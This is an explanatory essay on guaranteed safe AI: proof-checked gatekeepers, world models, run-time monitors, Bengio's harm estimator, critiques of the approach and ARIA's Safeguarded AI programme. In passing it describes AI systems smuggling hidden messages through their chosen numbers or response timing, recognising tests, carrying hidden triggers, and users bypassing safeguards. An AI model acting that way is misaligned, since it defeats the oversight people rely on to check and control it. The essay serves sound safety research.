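Ten drivers can override the schedule and draw up to 70 kilowatts between them. Nobody has data on how often they will, so the model allows any extra load k from 0 to 70 without giving it a probability. The specification permits an overload in at most 10 half-hours per million, or about one every six years. The verifier therefore has to prove that

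> for every k from 0 to 70, P(D + a + k > 500) ≤ 10 in a million.

The AI first proposes a schedule of 280 kilowatts. If nobody overrides it, the cable overloads only when the houses draw more than 220 kilowatts, which happens at most 5 times in a million. If all ten drivers override it, the cable overloads when the houses draw more than 150 kilowatts, and the risk may be as high as 100 in a million. The verifier cannot prove the claim, so the gatekeeper rejects the schedule.

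A modeller might instead have guessed a 5 per cent chance that all ten drivers would override and a 95 per cent chance that none would. Based on that guess, the average risk would be at most 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 5 = 9.75 in a million, and the gatekeeper would have allowed the action.

The AI next proposes 230 kilowatts. Even if all ten drivers override, an overload now happens only if the houses draw more than 200 kilowatts, so the risk is at most 5 in a million. The verifier issues a certificate containing this proof and the facts it used. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which can be very hard in a larger system. Dalrymple and colleagues point to a proof checker that takes only a few hundred lines of code. The street's residents would have to trust that checker, the model and the specification, but not the AI that found the proof.

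The gatekeeper then releases the order for one half-hour, after which the AI needs a new certificate. Meanwhile, a monitor compares the meter readings with the model. If the ten cars draw 90 kilowatts, which the model rules out, the certificate no longer applies, and a simple backup controller stops the scheduled charging, much like the run-time filters described earlier.

A safe action can still carry a hidden message. If the AI may choose any whole number from 0 to 230, its choice can convey almost eight bits to someone watching the meter. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. For example, if the task were to find the largest whole number that provably meets the limit, the AI could only answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A reader of her post pointed out that the time the AI takes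 to answer could also carry information, so the gatekeeper would have to control that too.

### Grades of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: none<br>1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 2: learned models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones<br>3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics<br>5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
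| Specification (0 to 7) | 0: none<br>1: human judges' impressions<br>2: ordinary language that an AI interprets | 3: handwritten formal rules for a few properties<br>4: logic with some concepts defined by neural networks<br>5: parts written by AI and audited by people | 6: handwritten rules for comprehensive safety<br>7: everything people might want in any context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 0: none<br>1 to 3: tests<br>4 and 5: automated searches for failures | 6 and 7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever<br>8: searches with known coverage after a limited time | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure<br>10: a proof short enough for people to read |

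They consider a verifier of at least grade 8 necessary for a strong guarantee. A high grade for one part does not make up for a fault in another. The three-row proof for the railway crossing would earn a 10 because anyone can read it. It still failed for fast trains because its audited, grade 3 model left out the seconds between readings.

An engineer might also use models of different grades for one system, such as a very rigorous model of a sensor and a much weaker one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian uncertainty, as the charging model does with the ten drivers, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself amount to a very advanced AI.

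### The case for proofs

The main argument for the proposal is that tests cannot cover situations that nobody has foreseen. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave differently afterwards, or contain a deliberately hidden trigger that testers have almost no chance of finding. Capable AI systems will also change the world they operate in, so past test conditions will become less representative of it.

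Even a simple test result is weaker evidence than it looks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without needing intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. They note that this estimate would no longer hold if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars. But even if other drivers didn't change, a car with a failure rate of exactly one in a million miles could easily complete the test without a failure, just as a set of random test games can miss a rare rule.

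Proponents of guaranteed safe AI compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better understanding of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence for calculating with models but weaker evidence for formal proof, because bridge builders also rely on measured materials and generous safety margins.

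The second argument is that people who distrust one another can check the same proof. A regulator could run its own checker on a company's certificate and challenge any assumption in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries ratified partly because each could verify what the others were doing. They also expect costs to fall, since developers could reuse a model and specification for the next AI system, whereas if they relied on testing they would have to repeat the full set of tests.

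A separate world model may also be easier to understand than the AI's policy. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. This advantage disappears when the AI's surroundings are as complicated as its policy, which is the case for an AI that talks to people.

### Bengio's system for estimating harm

For many domains, nobody can write a single model that experts would accept. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who co-authored the framework, proposes a system that learns many possible models and tracks how plausible each one is. Dalrymple and colleagues call it "Cautious Scientist AI". It would answer questions, including how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm, but it would have no goals of its own and take no actions.

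For each theory T and the available data, the system would estimate P(T | data), the probability that the theory is true. The overall risk of an action a is then

> P(harm | a, data) = Σ P(harm | a, T) · P(T | data), summed over all theories T.

Suppose an AI proposes running the street's cable close to its limit for an hour, and the data are consistent with three theories:

| Condition of the cable | Probability of the theory | Chance of a fire |
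|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 0.01% |
| Worn | 9% | 0.1% |
| Damaged at a joint | 1% | 20% |

An ordinary network might use only the first theory and output a risk of 0.01 per cent with high confidence. The weighted average is about 0.22 per cent, nearly all of it from the third theory. A more cautious gatekeeper could use the worst prediction of any theory with a probability of at least 1 per cent. Here that prediction is a risk of 20 per cent. If the risk limit were 1 per cent, a gatekeeper using the average would allow the action, but the more cautious one would block it until someone had inspected the joints.

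A real problem has too many theories to list. The proposal therefore uses *generative flow networks*, which are neural networks trained to generate theories roughly in proportion to their probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the networks' estimates to approach the correct probabilities with more training, but that doesn't establish how large the gatekeeper's current error is. Both rules also fail if no theory includes the joint, and someone still has to define which outcomes count as harm.

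In 2024 Bengio became scientific director of a British research programme on guaranteed safe AI. The t3n article *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren* described the programme's planned gatekeepers as purely hypothetical at the time. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the kind of non-agentic AI he proposes.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that the world models can be good enough, because proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk to software.

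Living things are even harder to simulate. Dickson describes a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting the effects of a new virus could mean simulating them for years. The simulation would also need *initial conditions*, a detailed description of the body at the start. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map one millionth of a human brain.

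Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. Dickson also says the proposal's supporters believe in failure rates of zero, although the framework explicitly accepts bounds on the probability of failure.

This reply works for the charging example. The loads on a cable add up in a known way, and the verifier needs only an upper limit on them, so it doesn't matter which kettle is on. But the probabilities come from past records and could become wrong if every house got a heat pump. Ammann considers the approach suitable for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour does not dominate.

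Her example of a table-tennis robot is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained the robot in simulation and represented the soft rubber of its bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for playing against people. But she acknowledges that this simplification has no proven error bound, so the example shows that a simple model can be useful but not that it is sound.

For viruses, Ammann proposes asking only whether the virus can enter a human cell, which is a narrower question than what an infection does to the whole body. A program would check every protein encoded by the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus enter a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. This check requires a model of only a tiny patch of cell membrane. It would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the larger screening system she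 describes is beyond current capabilities.

Even a perfect version would prove only that a virus cannot enter cells on its own. The DNA sequence could still encode a toxin that works without entering a cell, or, in Dickson's example, someone could insert the sequence directly into human DNA with a gene-editing tool.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, proposes in a comment on Ammann's post that a biosafety board approve a list of sequences and that a DNA synthesis machine make only those. The proof would then concern the machine, not the biology, and would have to show that the machine compares each order with the list and resists tampering. This is a much more realistic goal, though the board would still have to judge what is safe, including whether someone could join approved fragments into something dangerous.

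Omohundro says that his earlier paper with Max Tegmark never proposed that a machine should work out which sequences are safe. But the 2024 framework, which both men co-authored, lists as an application an AI that uses a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson's objection does apply to that example.

The two sides largely agree that the approach offers little for chatbots, the most familiar use of AI. Dickson argues that nobody can model everyone who might read a chatbot's answer or how they might use it. Ammann also considers guaranteed safe chatbots unpromising, because language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.

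Ammann expects AI to reduce the work of modelling by suggesting parts of a model and finding cases the model gets wrong, while experts review the result. She cites a rise from 26 to 63 per cent in one year on a benchmark of formal mathematics problems. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would help much with models and specifications until it was superintelligent, which he thought would be too late. The evidence from the language models that wrote game programs is mixed. They could turn a complete description into accurate code, but they did not discover a rule that the description left out.

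### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, argued in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, but reply that their approach checks what the AI proposes rather than its weights.

His second objection is harder to answer. He argued that proving an action safe in the world model does not solve the safety problem, because someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort on identifying the threats directly.

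Ammann answers that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes them visible. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be operating in a world that can be modelled accurately enough. But this shows at most that the AI could have such a model. People might be unable to read it or to write their own in time.

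Making assumptions visible helps when someone can test them. The residents can check the cable's rating and measure how much power the ten cars can draw. They can then use the model-error bound from the discussion of closed loops to see how much a small mistake in the probabilities matters. A written assumption about how millions of people will react to a new technology is just as visible, but no one can test it before the technology exists.

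The specification raises the same difficulty. Under the framework's possible definition of harm, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level and another action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a driver finds her car only 30 per cent charged in the morning. Whether the AI harmed her depends on whether the default is a full battery or a fair share of the available power, and a proof cannot settle which default is right. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and want communities to decide together which risks are acceptable.

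Young argues more broadly in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that approaches based on specifying correct behaviour face fundamental limits. One argument is that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. As with neural networks, this result concerns the hardest cases, so engineers may still be able to verify a system they designed to be easy to check.

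Hatfield-Dodds complained in a comment on Ammann's post that supporters cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He didn't believe that sound models could be precise enough to prove anything useful, and called the proposal "vaporware". Another commenter answered that the framework was less than a year old and that several funded projects would test it.

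His complaint about scope is fair, because a guarantee for a charging schedule does not protect anyone from an AI that manipulates people through conversation. Ammann's best response is that narrow guarantees can still reduce the damage such an AI could do, for example by making power grids and water supplies harder to attack.

Hatfield-Dodds also said that a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but the guarantee depends on a condition that the monitor checks. The proof for the charging order holds only if the ten cars draw no more than 70 kilowatts.

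### Matching a certificate to a machine

Dickson's last objection concerns the promise that anyone can check a proof. A buyer may confirm that every step is valid but still not know whether the proof describes her machine, which could have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

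Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, together with hardware that resists or reveals tampering. A buyer who runs the program herself can easily compare its hash with the one in the certificate, as the Vehicle tool does for a neural network. If the program runs on someone else's computer, she has to trust the hardware that reports the hash. Physical inspection may still be necessary, although inspecting one type of secure chip would be easier than inspecting every machine that contains it.

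### The British programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as the first programme director. The original plan had strands on mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. It aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in real industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers.

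The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) put the programme's funding at £59 million and reported that nine teams would work on applications. One Oxford project is on AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. According to the university, grid operators have not adopted this kind of AI because it lacks safety guarantees. The team plans to write safety specifications and a series of test problems, the parts the critics consider hardest.

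In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand, shortly before applications for its next phase closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The strand was meant to fund a specialised team to develop AI that could use the programme's tools. But each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the necessary abilities would soon appear without ARIA's money. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no team.

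The programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), appeared in May, with Ammann as programme director. It moved the £18 million intended for machine learning to the mathematical tools. It also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and shifted the programme's aim towards making society more resilient to AI. The reasons for these changes were the speed of AI progress and politics, and neither is evidence that a gatekeeper would fail technically. But the programme no longer depends on governments or companies agreeing to put their most powerful systems behind a gatekeeper.

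The tools are meant to let many AI agents build and check formal models together. They include a common modelling language that covers both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and a database that can require a proof before it accepts a change. The programme also aims to help people review the results. The thesis acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust has to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. This is close to Hatfield-Dodds's point, and the programme's response is to build tools that look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. The thesis also lists as unsolved Dickson's question of how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to a given system.

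Cybersecurity is now the first application. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet. AI is making more people capable of sophisticated attacks on these connections. He said the programme had chosen new applications because he expected AI to change society sooner. The programme therefore had to make a difference earlier, and feedback comes much faster in information technology. He also wanted a toolkit that lets people oversee AI systems well as they carry out longer research tasks on their own. An American military research programme, HACMS, had already shown that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. This took a lot of human work, which ARIA hopes AI will reduce.

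Software also suits the method because a world model of software can be much more accurate. A program's behaviour follows from written instructions, so the modeller does not have to guess at the laws that govern it, but still has to make assumptions about the hardware and the attacker's abilities. The plan in the thesis is to move on to systems in energy, transport and medicine as the tools improve. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open how far it will get by then and whether the AI models it relies on will remain steerable through 2030.

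A project by Google DeepMind, outside the ARIA programme, supports the choice of software. *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, a UA.News summary of an Ars Technica report, describes how AI agents helped prove several security properties of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app in four weeks. The proofs cover only parts of the protocol, and the researchers found no new weaknesses in those parts. When they tested older versions with known faults, the system identified the faults and could not complete the proofs. People still guided and reviewed the work at key stages, and earlier verification by Signal's developers had made it faster.
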